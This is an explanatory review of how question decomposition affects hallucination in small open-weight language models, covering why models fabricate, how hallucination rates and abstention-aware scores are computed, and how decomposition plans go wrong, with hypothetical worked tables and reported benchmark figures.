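# Question decomposition and hallucination in open-weight language models

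## Multi-hop questions, fabricated answers and question decomposition

In question decomposition, a person or program splits a hard question into simpler ones, a language model answers those, and a final step combines the answers. Researchers mostly use it on questions that join several facts. It changes how the model reaches an answer but adds nothing to what the model has stored, so it is not obvious that it should stop the model from making things up. This matters most for small models that people download and run themselves, because they hold the fewest facts and tend to invent the most.

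### What a fabricated answer is

A fabricated answer, or hallucination, is a wrong or unsupported answer that the model states as fact instead of saying it does not know. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) collected many by asking models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and running the output through an automatic checker. Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), produced 215 references, of which the checker confirmed 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years. The true count may be slightly above 22, because when people rechecked a sample from all the models, the checker's only mistakes were real papers it had failed to find. The prompt also allowed only a list, which left the model little room for abstention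 (declining to answer).

Why answer at all when the fact is missing? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, locate the cause in two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Take birthdays. Nothing in a person's name gives away the date, and for every correct date there are 364 wrong ones that look just as plausible. Their proof turns the model into a yes/no judge of whether a statement is valid, by checking whether the model gives the statement more than a threshold probability, and tests that judge on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. If the judge is wrong on a share err_iiv of the mix, then

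$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of false statements among those the model generates, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and of erroneous plausible statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. Where the facts follow no pattern the judge does badly, and so the model must generate errors. One consequence is easy to remember: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would escape the bound, but it would also have stopped imitating the text.

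The second stage, post-training, turns this raw model into an assistant and could in principle teach it to decline to answer when it is unsure. Most tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that present guesses as fact.

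A small model can still carry some trace of its own ignorance. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and found internal signals that switch on almost only for names the model can recall facts about, and others that switch on almost only for names it cannot. These signals affect whether the model answers. Asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, the model declined to answer, but it made up an answer when the researchers artificially strengthened the "known" signal. Strengthening the "unknown" signal in the 2-billion-parameter model produced refusals almost every time, and the effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model. So at least some fabrication happens in models that have an internal warning signal a prompting method could use.

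### Why people run small models, and what these lack

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People often loosely call such models open-source. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which also requires the developer to release the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's output probabilities for any input. A closed model, such as ChatGPT in a browser, gives the user only its replies. "Small" has no agreed definition, but a limit of about 10 billion parameters includes the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters used in many decomposition experiments.

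People accept weaker models for practical reasons. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions privacy restrictions, applications that run on the user's device, and decisions that cannot wait. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters that takes up about 1.8 gigabytes when compressed and runs offline on an iPhone 14. Small models are also cheap to rent. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at 3 to 11 US cents per million tokens (words or pieces of words).

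Small models can store fewer facts than large ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) draws on earlier measurements that put storage at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters could hold at most 2 to 4 gigabytes of facts. A founding year takes about 9 bits even if the model can already narrow it down to the last five centuries, and the model cannot work out the year by reasoning. Li tested 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in how many obscure facts they got right. Release date made no detectable difference. Newer small models reason much better than older ones of the same size, but they do not seem to hold more facts.

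Microsoft's researchers deliberately removed facts, such as the result of a particular Premier League match, from the training text to leave capacity for reasoning. Their 3.8-billion-parameter model beat Mixtral, which has 45 billion parameters in total, on school mathematics problems (82.5% against 64.7%) but lost to it on trivia (64.0% against 82.2%).

Small models mainly retain the well-known part of the record. Smith and colleagues found that the references Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Small models are therefore likely to struggle with questions that join facts together, since a single obscure fact is enough to make them fail.

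### One question, asked three ways

A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires joining two or more facts, each called a hop. Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, give the example of naming the top scorer in the first season of the club that won back-to-back Champions League titles. To answer, one must list the recent winners, see which club repeated, and only then look for the scorer. They note that small models fabricate more often than large ones, and that an early mistake carries through to the end.

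For example, Madhwal and colleagues break the question "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" into three sub-questions, lightly reworded here.

1. Which countries were the founding members of the European Union?
2. What is the capital city of each of those countries?
3. Which of those cities lies furthest north?

Done by hand, the first step gives Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, and the second gives their capitals, Brussels, Paris, Berlin, Rome, Luxembourg and Amsterdam. Berlin, at about 52.5 degrees north, is slightly farther north than Amsterdam, at about 52.4, so the answer is Germany. But the answer depends on how one reads the question, and a one-word reply doesn't show which reading was used. Someone who counts all twelve states that were members when the Union was formally established in 1993 will answer Denmark,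 and someone who uses Bonn, West Germany's capital in the 1950s, will answer the Netherlands.

Direct prompting gives the model the whole question and asks for that one-word reply, "Germany" or "the Netherlands". The output doesn't show any combining of facts that led to it.

In single-call decomposition, the model writes the six countries, the six capitals and the northernmost city in one continuous output. This is also called assistive or chain-of-thought decomposition. As in an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step before answering, but it follows a list of sub-questions instead of reasoning in free form.

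Separate-call decomposition (called incremental or factored in the papers) gives each sub-question a fresh prompt. The first call contains only the question about founding members. A program copies the six countries from the answer into the second sub-question, then copies the six capitals into the third. The third call returns "Berlin", but the answer to the original question should be a country. A final call therefore includes the original question and the chain of sub-questions and answers, and the model answers "Germany".

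Now suppose the model omits Germany at the first step. With separate calls, the second and third prompts contain nothing that would let the model restore it. The model correctly names the five remaining capitals and correctly picks Amsterdam from them, but the final answer is wrong. In a single call, the model can still see the earlier steps and usually the original question, so it has some chance of repairing the list. But it can also skew its sub-answers towards a conclusion that the original question suggested. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) separated the calls to limit this bias.

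The example assumes that the sub-questions are good. In practice, a model or prompt called a decomposer writes them, and a poor decomposer can ruin the answer before the model has recalled any facts. Madhwal and colleagues removed that risk by using a gold decomposition, a set of sub-questions that people had checked.

### Memory, supplied passages and search

The source of the facts matters as much as how the question is split. In the closed-book setting, the model has only what it learned in training. In the reading setting, the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer, possibly alongside irrelevant ones. In the retrieval setting, a search system adds documents to the prompt, but they may not contain the facts needed to answer the question.

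The cause of a wrong answer differs in each case. If the model answered closed-book, it lacked a fact or failed to combine the facts it had. If it was given a passage, it misread the passage. Kalai and colleagues call an answer that contradicts the passage an intrinsic hallucination, and one that contradicts the training data or the outside world an extrinsic hallucination. If the model used retrieval, the search itself may have failed.

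Five datasets come up often. HotpotQA (2018) pairs multi-hop questions, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, with Wikipedia passages. 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) also comes with Wikipedia passages, some relevant and some included as distractors. MuSiQue (2022) combines single-hop questions into multi-hop ones. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, all designed to be multi-hop, such as "when did the first branch of the world's largest coffeehouse chain open?" TriviaQA (2017) contains questions and answers written by trivia enthusiasts and serves mainly to test whether a model has learned a fact at all.

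Studies can use the same dataset in different settings. TriviaQA began as a reading test with documents attached, but *Chainpoll* (2023) notes that later work tends to drop the documents and use the questions to test a model's memory. Madhwal and colleagues ask HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions closed-book, while Sengupta and Wang pool each dataset's passages into an index and let a small model search it, so scores from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

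*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that a web search tool raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on French trivia questions from 0.47 to 0.79, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 0.51 to 0.63, perhaps because the older model writes worse search queries. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a smaller model with search substantially outperformed a larger one without it on short factual questions. Multi-hop questions are harder to answer with search, since the second search often depends on the result of the first. When *AgentFloor* (2026) tested tasks that chain two tool calls, no open-weight model reached its 80% reliability threshold.

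### From accuracy to fabrication

Question decomposition predates the current models. In 2020 Tomer Wolfson and colleagues published BREAK, a benchmark that treated decomposition as a separate task, which was to list the steps needed to answer a given question. Three prompting methods followed in 2022. Self-ask, from Ofir Press and colleagues, has the model write and answer follow-up questions before it gives a final answer. Least-to-most prompting, from Denny Zhou and colleagues, has the model solve sub-problems in order, using each answer to solve the next. Decomposed prompting, from Tushar Khot and colleagues, uses a separate prompt designed for each sub-task.

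Most of this work aimed at accuracy. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues instead aimed for reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer, and accepted somewhat lower accuracy than chain of thought in exchange. Researchers began to target fabrication around the same time. In Chain-of-Verification, a method from Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues, the model drafts an answer and then checks it through separate questions. In 2026, Madhwal and colleagues used decomposition to decide when a model should say "I don't know".

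Accuracy and fabrication are easy to confuse because in many tests one determines the other. The prompts in the main comparison by Madhwal and colleagues instruct the model to answer even if unsure, so each additional right answer means one fewer wrong answer. When a model may decline to answer, the two rates can vary separately. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for two open-weight models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, without web access. The larger model answered 29.8% of all questions correctly and 49.1% wrongly, while the smaller answered 15.5% correctly and 53.2% wrongly. The larger model was right nearly twice as often but fabricated almost as much, because it left only about 21% of the questions unanswered, compared with 31% for the smaller. Evaluations of decomposition therefore need to measure separately whether it yields more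 right answers and whether it yields fewer confident wrong ones.

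## How fabricated answers are counted

On a test of N questions, a model answers C correctly, answers W incorrectly and declines to answer U, so C + W + U = N. Researchers calculate four fractions from these counts and use the name "hallucination rate" for two of them.

- Accuracy is C/N, the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The error rate is W/N, the share of all questions that it gets wrong. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, call this the hallucination ratio.
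- The Artificial Analysis rate is W/(W+U). It leaves out the questions the model got right and gives the share of the rest on which the model answered wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks models, publishes it as the "hallucination rate" of AA-Omniscience, its test of 6,000 factual questions.
- Precision is C/(C+W), the share of the model's answers that are right.

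Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue in *HalluWorld* that benchmarks define hallucination so inconsistently that it is unclear whether a remedy that works in one setting works in another. The choice of denominator for the hallucination rate alone can cause much of this problem.

### Three systems, 1,000 questions

Suppose system X prompts a model directly, and system Y has the same model decompose each question. Neither may decline to answer. System Z also decomposes each question, but it may reply "I don't know". The counts below are hypothetical.

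| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 350 | 250 |
| Wrong | 700 | 650 | 250 |
| Abstained | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Accuracy, C/N | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Error rate, W/N | 70% | 65% | 25% |
| Artificial Analysis rate, W/(W+U) | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Precision, C/(C+W) | 30% | 35% | 50% |

Y beats X on accuracy, error rate and precision. These three measures are equivalent here because both systems must always answer, so precision equals accuracy and the error rate is one minus accuracy. The Artificial Analysis rate is 100% for both systems and would stay at 100% however much decomposition helped. Z has the lowest accuracy but the best score on every other measure.

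The Artificial Analysis rate can rise even when a system only improves. If Z turned 100 of its abstentions into right answers and made no new mistakes, its error rate would stay at 25% and its precision would rise from 50% to 58%. But its Artificial Analysis rate would rise from 33% to 38%, because the same 250 wrong answers would be divided by a smaller total of wrong answers and abstentions. A decomposition prompt could have this effect if it helps a model recall facts it otherwise recalls unreliably.

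The two rates rank OpenAI's two gpt-oss models differently on PersonQA. The larger model has a slightly lower error rate. But its Artificial Analysis rate is higher, at 70% compared with 63%, because the smaller model declines to answer more often.

The error rate is the most direct measure of whether decomposition reduces fabrication, but only when read alongside accuracy, because a model that declines every question has an error rate of zero.

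### What a wrong answer should cost

To choose between Y and Z, one has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai and colleagues propose putting that price in the prompt. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

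$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give fines of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for the middle one, which is a slip.) The three systems then score as follows over the 1,000 questions.

| Threshold t | Fine per wrong answer | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 350 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −400 | −300 | 0 |
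| 0.75 | 3 | −1,800 | −1,600 | −500 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6,000 | −5,500 | −2,000 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, Y scores highest and Z lowest. Z overtakes X at a threshold of 0.1 and overtakes Y at 0.2. Z gives 100 fewer right answers than Y but also 400 fewer wrong ones, so anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right one does good should prefer Z. But at a threshold of 0.5, Z only ties with a system that never answers, and at 0.75 all three score below that system.

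Accuracy is the same rule with t set to zero, which is why Kalai and colleagues argue that current tests reward guessing. Their proof holds whatever the model believes about the possible answers. They also found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they checked gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies on a ten-point scale, and under its marking guide "I don't know" may score below a passable reply that contains factual errors. Some exams for people have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers, as India's JEE does and the American SAT used to.

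The 2026 journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measures the incentive by testing a simple safeguard on four leading closed models. With the safeguard, a model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% and its error rate from about 44% to about 14%. GPT-5 would therefore score lower with the safeguard on a leaderboard ranked by accuracy. If each error instead loses one point, the safeguard raises GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.28.

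The same researchers also ran GPT-5-mini with and without an instruction never to abstain. Without it, the model got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. With it, the model got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The instruction therefore added about six right answers and 56 wrong ones per hundred questions. A decomposition prompt that demands an answer to every sub-question might have a similar effect, and an accuracy score would show the added right answers but not the added wrong ones.

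A stated threshold has its own weaknesses. Users rarely state one, as the journal version acknowledges, and the right penalty depends on how the answer is used. In the journal version's example, inventing an acronym's expansion does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit.

Two well-known tests use a fixed trade-off between right and wrong answers. One of them, the AA-Omniscience Index, adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and an Artificial Analysis rate of 81%, which gives an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%, which gives a higher index of about −6, even though GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly.

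The other compromise comes from SimpleQA. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, which cleans the set up and cuts it to 1,000 questions, keep its headline score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision. In terms of the counts, this is

$$F=\frac{2C}{N+C+W}$$

and it gives X 30%, Y 35% and Z 33%. An extra guess raises F whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current value of F. Z would therefore gain from any guess with better than a one-in-six chance, so the score discourages only wild guessing.

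### Deciding whether an answer is right

These formulas all require answers that have already been sorted into right, wrong and abstained. The easiest way to sort them is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if its text equals the reference answer, usually after a program has lowercased both and removed punctuation. Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer unless the reference itself is wrong. But it marks "Bombay" wrong when the reference is "Mumbai", and "Sasha and Malia Obama" wrong when the reference is "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama". Because it has only two outcomes, it also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer unless the researchers check for abstentions separately.

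Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. One question in SimpleQA Verified asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, which is June 24, 1896. The answer "June 24, 1897" is wrong but scores 0.67 because two of its three words match. Another question asks who governed Assam in early 1949. A 15-word reply that repeats the question in a full sentence and ends with the correct name, Sri Prakasa, scores only about 0.24 because just two of its words match. A drop in token F1 may therefore mean only that a model's answers have become longer, which decomposition prompts can easily cause.

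Many researchers now use a second language model to mark answers. Madhwal and colleagues did so because they found exact match too brittle. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, follows written rules that accept aliases, abbreviations and different units, allow some numerical error, and require exact dates. Such judges can be very reliable on short answers. Zhao and colleagues compared their judge's marks with people's on 300 randomly chosen replies and found two disagreements.

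The hard cases are replies that could count as either a wrong answer or an abstention. To find them, Haas and colleagues had a judge model mark each reply ten times with increased randomness, then read the replies whose marks varied most. One question asks how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department. The reference answer is seven, but a model replied that the series doesn't give an exact number. This could be marked as a false claim or an abstention, and the choice changes the hallucination rate. Their revised instructions for the judge settle several such cases.

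- A reply that lists several candidates without committing to one counts as not attempted, so a model cannot score by listing guesses.
- A hedged reply that does commit to an answer gets the mark that the answer deserves.
- Each numerical question has its own accepted range. The old judge failed "8,333" when the reference was 8,282 volunteers, and the new one passes it because the range runs from 8,199 to 8,365.

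*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) lists several drawbacks of using judges: bias towards their own output, fabrication, high cost and poor reproducibility. The journal version of Kalai's paper adds that judges sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, even in mathematics. This matters when comparing a one-word direct answer with a decomposed answer that includes a page of plausible steps. Showing the judge only the final answer avoids much of the problem.

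Long answers have to be scored differently because one reply may contain dozens of claims. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, covers only short answers for this reason and leaves open whether models that do well on them are also more truthful in long ones. FActScore, a method that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, scores long answers. As Oukelmoun and colleagues describe it, a program splits the text into atomic facts, a language model checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the share that the source supports. A biography with nine supported statements and one fabricated statement scores 90%.

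That share can rate a model too low or too high. A true statement that Wikipedia omits counts against the model, while a model that writes two safe sentences can beat one that writes twenty informative ones with a single error. The share also gives an invented middle name the same weight as an invented criminal conviction. Oukelmoun and colleagues' own method is much stricter. It checks a reply against a supplied document and flags the whole reply if the document contradicts any one claim more strongly than it supports it. Under that rule, the ten-statement biography could fail entirely. Both conventions are valid, but their results cannot be compared with each other.

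### Scoring a method that catches wrong answers

Some methods only decide whether to pass on the model's answer or replace it with "I don't know". Madhwal and colleagues propose one that declines when the direct and decomposed answers disagree, and they score it as a detector of wrong answers. Precision here is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method rejects. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and is a different measure from token F1 and the SimpleQA score.

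Detection F1 depends heavily on how often the model is wrong in the first place. A program that rejects every answer has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the model's error rate e, so

$$F_1=\frac{2e}{1+e}$$

Qwen3-8B gets 88.4% of the multi-hop questions in FRAMES wrong when prompted directly, so rejecting every answer gives an F1 of 0.94 for detecting wrong answers. The two versions of the disagreement method score 0.93 and 0.94. Asking the model "Are you sure?" and rejecting the answer if it says no scores 0.88, which is worse than rejecting every answer. On Mintaka, an easier set, GPT-5.1 gets 13.8% wrong, and rejecting every answer gives an F1 of only 0.24. A high F1 for a small model on hard questions may therefore reflect little more than the difficulty of the questions.

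AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, largely avoids this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a stronger rejection than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. If a method only accepts or rejects, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it rejects and the share of right answers it keeps. Rejecting everything gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. For Qwen3-8B on FRAMES, the disagreement method reaches 0.73 to 0.74 and "Are you sure?" reaches 0.71, so both can tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree, which the F1 scores did not show.

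A detector with a decent AUROC can still pass on more wrong answers than right ones. If a model gets 884 of 1,000 questions wrong and 116 right, a detector that rejects 90% of the wrong answers and keeps 60% of the right ones has an AUROC of 0.75, but it passes on about 88 wrong answers and 70 right ones. Papers on abstention would be easier to use if they reported C, W and U before and after filtering.

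### Published rates for open-weight models

Few publications give all three counts for open-weight models, and fewer still for small ones. SimpleQA Verified includes only one open-weight model, DeepSeek R1, which has far more than 10 billion parameters. The table below combines DeepSeek R1's result with those of the two gpt-oss models on PersonQA and of three small models that Madhwal and colleagues tested on FRAMES. None of the models could search the web or consult documents. The DeepSeek and gpt-oss figures date from 2025, and those for the three small models from 2026.

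| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained | W/(W+U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (0528) | SimpleQA Verified | 32.7% | 63.7% | 3.6% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | PersonQA | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | PersonQA | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | FRAMES | 11.9% | 88.1% | not allowed | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | FRAMES | 11.6% | 88.4% | not allowed | 100% |
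| Llama 3.1 8B | FRAMES | 8.9% | 91.1% | not allowed | 100% |

Rows from different tests can't be used to rank the models, because the questions differ. SimpleQA Verified deliberately keeps questions that leading models miss, while FRAMES questions each require several facts. Whether a model may decline to answer matters at least as much. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses questions about invented terms and names, so any reply except an abstention is a fabrication. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 7.3% of cases, Qwen 2.5 7B in 9.1%, Mistral 7B in 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%. Llama 3.1 8B thus has a hallucination rate of 7% or 91%, depending on the questions and on whether it may decline.

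Instructions to decline can also make models decline too often. Zhao and colleagues told models to answer only when sure, but dropped the instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 after those two declined more than 80% of the questions.

Larger open-weight models do not reliably fabricate less. In *AA-Omniscience*, the 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B has modest accuracy and a low Artificial Analysis rate, whereas gpt-oss-120b is less reliable than Claude 4.5 Haiku at similar accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* lists the smallest gpt-oss among the models that do badly on both knowledge and reliability. Among newer models, Liu and colleagues report error rates of 9.3% for Kimi K2.6, 14.3% for GLM-5 and 23.3% for Qwen-3-30B. Their questions were about small simulated grid worlds that the models had just observed, so these rates reflect reading and tracking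 what happened and are weak evidence about recall.

### What decomposition papers report

Most papers on decomposition and other multi-hop methods report only some form of accuracy. *BELLE* (2025), in which several model instances debate how to tackle a question, reports exact match, token F1 and accuracy. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), another debate method, tests ten open-weight models and reports accuracy as marked by a judge. Its gains over the strongest alternative range from 1.3 to 6.5 percentage points. Unusually, Madhwal and colleagues also report F1 and AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

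Accuracy determines the error rate only if the model had to answer every question. If it could decline and the number of abstentions is not reported, 35% accuracy could mean an error rate anywhere from 0 to 65%.

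## Writing the sub-questions

The decomposer writes a plan, which is an ordered list of sub-questions. It does not need the answers to write the plan. When a sub-question depends on an earlier answer, the decomposer uses a placeholder for that answer.

*Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) introduced a notation that later work still uses. One question in its dataset, BREAK, asks when an animated character first appeared, but identifies the character only as voiced by the actress who played Pearl Gallagher in the sitcom *Diff'rent Strokes*. The plan for answering it, lightly reworded, has three steps.

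1. Return the actress who played Pearl Gallagher in *Diff'rent Strokes*.
2. Return the animated character that #1 voices.
3. Return the year in which #2 first appeared.

Here "#1" stands for the answer to step 1. The actress is Mary Jo Catlett, the character is Mrs. Puff from *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and the year is 1999.

In the full notation each step performs one of 13 operations, such as selecting, filtering, counting or comparing. The plan above uses a coarser "high-level" version, which keeps a long description like step 1 whole because every extra step gives the answering model another chance to make a mistake. Crowd workers wrote the 83,978 plans in BREAK using only placeholders, words from the question and a short list of function words. Experts checked 500 of the plans and found 97.4% correct.

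Madhwal and colleagues write their gold decompositions as small programs. Each line names a variable, states whether its value should be a single item or a list, and gives the sub-question, with earlier variables in curly brackets. The declared type keeps the answers in a form that the next line can use.

### How a plan goes wrong

A usable plan covers every hop and adds nothing that isn't in the original question. Each sub-question has to make sense on its own, and its placeholders have to refer to answers that already exist. The table shows four ways to break the *Diff'rent Strokes* plan, with wrong answers invented for illustration.

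| Fault | Broken plan | How the model might go on | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hop | Return the actress who played Pearl Gallagher; return the year in which #1 first appeared | It dates the actress's own career, from *Hello, Dolly!* on Broadway | 1964 |
| Unclear on its own | Steps 1 and 2 as before; return the year in which the character first appeared | The last prompt names no character, so it assumes Mickey Mouse | 1928 |
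| Wrong order | Return the animated character that a *Diff'rent Strokes* cast member voices; return the actress who played Pearl Gallagher; return the year in which #1 first appeared | It picks another cast member, Danny Cooksey, who voiced Montana Max | 1990 |
| Added premise | Step 1 as before; return the character in *The Simpsons* that #1 voices; return the year in which #2 first appeared | It assigns her a character she never voiced | 1989 |

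The wrong-order plan is the hardest to catch. Cooksey voiced Montana Max, Catlett played Pearl Gallagher, and Montana Max first appeared in 1990. Someone who checked those facts one at a time would find no error, yet the answer to the original question is wrong.

An unclear sub-question does the most harm when each sub-question is sent in a separate call. In a single call, the name "Mrs. Puff" appears one line above the vague question. A separate call contains only the vague question, so if the prompt also requires an answer, the model has to guess.

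All of these faults occur in real systems. In *D²Plan*, Luo, Wu and Feng (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to plan searches. It wrote an average of 3.20 sub-questions for four-hop MuSiQue questions, so it often skipped or merged a hop. They also describe a search model that dropped a time limit in the original question when it wrote its next query, and then searched for the wrong thing. Their remedy is to have the planner rewrite each sub-question as soon as the answer it depends on is known.

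*MixGR* (2024) gives an example of a model adding a premise while splitting text into simple statements. The question asked what larger waves, and waves carrying more sediment, cause more of. The model returned two statements that the waves cause more erosion, a word that was not in the question. Erosion is a sensible guess, but the model had answered the question while splitting it, and any later step would have relied on that answer.

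Plans can also include unnecessary sub-questions. For a question about where Ulrich Walter's employer has its headquarters, one version of Luo and colleagues' planner generated a first sub-question about who Ulrich Walter was. This requires an extra call and gives a small model another chance to make something up.

A poor plan can give worse results than no plan. Wolfson and colleagues tested a system on HotpotQA questions that searched Wikipedia separately for each step of a plan. With plans written by people, the system scored 34.6% exact match, about the same as an ordinary system that searched once for the whole question (33.6%). It scored 28.8% with plans from a trained decomposer and 18.9% with plans from hand-written grammar rules. The comparison with the single-search system is somewhat unfair to decomposition, because the step-by-step system could not handle yes/no steps and its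 reader had been trained on a different dataset. But these limitations applied equally to all three kinds of plan, so the drop from 34.6% to 18.9% comes from the plans.

### Scoring plans, and what happens on unfamiliar questions

The simplest score for a plan is exact match with a reference plan. Han and Gardent (2025) used it in *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, a Google model with about 0.8 billion parameters, on plans from one of three datasets at a time and tested each version on all three. The first number in each cell below is exact match. The second is graph edit distance, which measures how much the model's plan must change to match the reference by adding, removing and replacing steps and links, where 0 means no difference.

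| Trained on | Tested on BREAK | Tested on MuSiQue | Tested on 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREAK | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.00 / 0.46 | 0.00 / 0.55 |
| MuSiQue | 0.00 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.22 / 0.43 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.00 / 0.61 | 0.01 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.02 |

One decomposer thus scores 0.18 on BREAK, while two others, trained on other datasets, score 0.00. The 0.87 in the bottom corner is high because the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA come from a small set of templates, which a model can learn.

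The zeros exaggerate the collapse, because a model that has learned one dataset's style can write a good plan and still never match the other's wording. BREAK plans use phrasing like "Return the year in which…", whereas MuSiQue uses ordinary questions beginning with "When did…". Exact match also rejects good plans within a single dataset. Wolfson and colleagues read 50 high-level plans from their trained decomposer and found that 8% matched the reference exactly, while another 46% differed in wording or structure but meant the same. Exact match therefore rejected about 85% of the good plans.

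Graph edit distance is less strict, but it still penalizes different wording when it compares two steps. The table is good evidence that a fine-tuned decomposer learns the conventions of its training set. It doesn't show how many of the mismatched plans would have led to a wrong answer, and Han and Gardent did not run the final questions through these mismatched decomposers.

### Better plans from small models

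Han and Gardent wanted plans for new kinds of question without paying people to write thousands of them. They used four open-weight models: Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Given five annotated examples from a dataset, each model wrote a plan for every training question. Each model then ranked all four plans for each question.

To show the panel what good and bad plans look like, Han and Gardent had GPT-4o damage correct plans by measured amounts, so the method still relies partly on a large model. The panel chose the winning plan by single transferable vote, a system some countries use in elections. This limits the effect of a model's preference for its own work, because one biased ranking rarely decides the vote. Han and Gardent then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on the winning plans, which took about eight hours per model on one graphics processor.

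To test the plans, they had an untuned Llama 3.1 8B answer the plans' sub-questions with the supporting passages in its prompt. The table shows exact match, in percent, for the plans and the final answers.

| Who wrote the plan | BREAK: plans | BREAK: answers | MuSiQue: plans | MuSiQue: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.5 | 36.3 | 1.7 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompted | 2.0 | 44.8 | 1.6 | 36.8 |
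| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 0.7 | 40.5 | 0.7 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 1.9 | 40.5 | 1.5 | 41.5 |
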